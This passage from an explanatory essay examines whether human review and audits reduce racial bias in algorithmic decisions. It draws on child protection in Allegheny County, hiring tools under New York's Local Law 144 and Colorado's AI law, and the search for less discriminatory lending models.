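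Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that nobody intended to use the score without people. They ask whether workers treat families more equally with the score than they did before. In referrals from 2010 to 2020, the racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points, from 11 points, after the score was introduced. The gap in removals of children from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or nearly half. A comparison with serious allegations, which the county must by law investigate whatever the score, gave a similar result for removals.

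The score had a large racial gap but made workers' decisions more equal, possibly because workers had been treating families at the same risk differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that they investigated 85 per cent of high-risk reports about Black children but 70 per cent of equally high-risk reports about white children. A default that raised both rates to 90 per cent would close the gap among high-risk reports, even if more Black children had high scores. This explanation fits the finding that the effect was concentrated among high-risk reports.

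Some of the gap may reflect real differences in danger to children, so a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also estimated the gap between children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which was 8.8 to 10.5 points before the score was introduced and shrank afterwards. Judging by later removals, they also found fewer unnecessary investigations and fewer missed cases for both races. But removals are also official decisions and may carry some of the same bias.

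*Better Together?* (2025) tested access to a risk score in a field experiment at another American child-protection agency. It also found a smaller racial gap, in this case among low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that only 4 per cent of the children involved were Black.

### Why the results differ

A simple model helps to compare these studies. Suppose a reviewer follows the program in a share *a* of cases, picked without regard to the case, and otherwise decides as they would alone. Then

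final gap = a × (program's gap) + (1 − a) × (reviewer's own gap)

When a person reviews a program's recommendations, the bias in the final decisions must lie between the program's and the reviewer's. In the Washington experiment, the results for extreme advice are consistent with people following the AI about 81 per cent of the time, whichever group it favoured. Starting from 49 per cent, they would choose mostly white candidates about 90 per cent of the time if the AI recommended only white candidates, and about 9 per cent of the time if it recommended none.

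Allegheny's workers do not fit this model. Their gap was 7 points, smaller than both the score's 18 points and their own earlier 9, so they must have disagreed with the score selectively, unless something else changed at the same time. Selective disagreement can also widen the gap. Cheng and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail hearings, in which judges who saw a risk score made decisions with a larger racial gap than either the score alone or their own earlier decisions.

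Much of the difference comes from what the reviewer knows beyond the program's data. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic program, so when they disagreed with it, they could be acting on a preference but not on new information. Allegheny's workers could read the allegation, which the score did not properly take into account. In one case Cheng and colleagues observed, a family had the highest possible score because of its long history with public services. The worker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and investigating the home would have achieved nothing.

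Many workers also thought that the score rated families too high if they relied on public services, because families with private insurance have fewer county records. Black families in the county tend to have more of these records, so correcting for this narrowed the racial gap even when a worker wasn't thinking about race. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe further evidence that such knowledge helped. When a technical fault produced some wrong scores, workers were less likely to follow them.

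The second difference is time. Participants in the Washington experiment had four minutes to review five CVs. In Allegheny, a caseworker gathered information and made a recommendation, a supervisor reviewed it, and colleagues discussed doubtful reports with each other. For some reports, the supervisor could send someone to visit the family before deciding. A bank that gives an officer nine seconds per refusal therefore has little reason to expect the Allegheny result.

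Finally, reviewers have their own biases, and even a reviewer with useful information and plenty of time can use both to justify a prejudice. German and Italian participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment tended to prefer people of their own nationality. Several Allegheny workers were concerned about racial bias in the reports they received, and this concern probably affected how they used their discretion.

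Fairer decisions may also be less accurate. According to Cheng and colleagues, the score predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the workers did. The workers say they were deciding a different question, such as whether a child was in danger now, while the score predicted whether the authorities would remove the child within two years. Whether their overrides were mistakes depends on which question the county should care about.

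### Whether algorithms are easier to inspect

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein turn the complaint about opacity around in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argue that the human mind is the harder of the two to inspect. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. People who discriminate can hide their reasons, and often do not know them.
2. Building an algorithm involves explicit choices about which outcome to predict, which data to use and how to train it, and companies can keep a record of each.
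3. Anyone with access to the algorithm can experiment on it by changing one fact about an applicant and running it again.
4. The records and experiments together can show which choice caused a disparity.
5. If the law requires companies to keep records and give access, it becomes easier to prove discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

The first step is right about individuals. A recruiter who rejects someone can always find a reason afterwards, and asking the same recruiter to judge the same CV again under another name would reveal the test. But outsiders can still detect discrimination by people in general, as the experiments with invented CVs did. These experiments are slow and expensive, and they mostly measure averages, so they rarely show why a particular recruiter rejected a particular applicant.

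The second step works better for a credit score than for a chatbot. A bank that trains a credit score has to choose what the score predicts, and a regulator can ask to see that choice. A recruiter who pastes 40 CVs into a language model and asks for the best five has not specified what "best" means, and another company trained the model. Even when someone makes explicit choices, the records may be lost. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, but many places have no such rule.

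Secrecy is the main obstacle to the third step. The plaintiffs in the Workday case had to go to court to get even part of the data. Frequent updates also make testing harder. If a company updates its model every month and deletes the old versions, an applicant who sues a year later can't test the version that screened them. For a language model, the experimenter also needs the employer's exact prompt, since the results of the CV audits varied with the prompt.

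A healthcare example supports the fourth step. Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues (2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. The researchers traced this to the choice to predict the cost of future treatment instead of illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra care from about 18 to 47 per cent. If several hundred doctors had made the selections, finding the cause so precisely would probably have been much harder.

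They could do this because they had the scores, the patients' health records and the patients' race. Elsewhere, data on race are often missing. American law requires mortgage lenders to record it, which is why Bartlett and colleagues could study them. For other consumer loans, the law generally forbids lenders to ask about race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses, with many errors. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions.

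These obstacles limit what Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion establishes about present systems, but they do not refute it, because the conclusion was conditional on record-keeping and access. Allegheny County's program is easier to inspect than Workday's system mainly because the county kept the score and the final decision for every report and shared them with researchers who were free to criticize it. The data from Workday lack even the applicants' ages.

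### Audits in place of a reviewer

If a program is easier to test than a person, an employer might test the program regularly instead of having a person review its decisions. Audits can replace reviewers for detecting patterns of discrimination, because an auditor has the totals for each group, while a recruiter sees one file at a time. But an auditor can't learn an applicant's circumstances from the totals, so applicants still need a person they can appeal to.

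Employers may keep a human reviewer for reasons other than reducing discrimination. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants thought better of an organization if a manager reviewed their rejection by an AI. A company could gain this goodwill from nominal supervision, even if the manager never changed a decision.

#### New York City

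New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023. Its design partly explains the gaps in coverage and compliance already described. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may legally keep using a tool after publishing a poor result, but that result could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Although fines can accumulate daily, an employer with a poor result may think it safer to publish nothing, especially if it can argue that the law doesn't cover its tool.

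An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that the law does not apply. Lucas Wright and colleagues called their study *Null Compliance* because of this ambiguity. Enforcement relied heavily on complaints, and the state comptroller found that the city had received only two in two years. Applicants seldom know enough to complain, a problem the audits were supposed to solve.

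A New York audit also measures the tool's output, not the final hiring decision. If recruiters override a fair tool in favour of people like themselves, as some of the professionals in Italy and Germany did, the bias will not appear in the published ratio. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring overrides as well. An employer could record the tool's recommendation, the recruiter's decision and the group of each applicant, then compare the gaps between groups before and after review.

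#### Colorado

Colorado tried to combine testing with human review in its 2024 AI law. The law covered systems that made important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, or were a substantial factor in them. An employer therefore could not avoid the law just by having a person sign off on the system's decisions. Companies had to assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. People had a right to appeal an adverse decision and to have a human review it where technically feasible.

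The law never took effect in that form. Colorado legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that applies from January 2027. The new law keeps the requirements for notices, explanations of adverse decisions and an opportunity for human review, but drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments. There is no evidence yet of how well it works.

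#### Less discriminatory alternatives

Even if an American employer shows that its business needs a practice with a disparate impact, the plaintiff can still win by identifying another practice that meets the need with less harm. This route is promising when the practice relies on software, because developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently.

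Suppose a bank tests two models on 10,000 past borrowers. The first predicts repayment correctly in 81.0 per cent of cases and would approve 60 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.75. The second is correct in 80.8 per cent of cases and would approve 58 per cent of group A and 51 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.88. The second model greatly reduces the disparity and makes only 20 more mistakes, a difference that may well be due to chance. A bank that tested only the first model would not know that it could avoid much of the disparity.

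Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models. A rejected applicant has neither the data nor the means to train an alternative, whereas the company already compares many models before choosing one. However, Benjamin Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the best alternative can be computationally intractable, although simple searches often find a better one. A model that looks fairer on past data may also be no fairer for new applicants.

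It is harder to agree on how much accuracy a company must give up to reduce a disparity. An independent monitor reviewed the American online lender Upstart and identified a model with a smaller disparity for Black applicants, but the review ended in 2024 without agreement on whether the model was accurate enough. In the invented example, a court would probably not accept 20 extra mistakes as a reason to keep the first model. If there were 300, the bank would have a serious argument for keeping it, and someone would have to decide how many bad loans to accept for a fairer approval rate. Loan officers who decide alone make the same trade-off, but nobody can retrain them many times to compare the alternatives, the way a model can be retrained.
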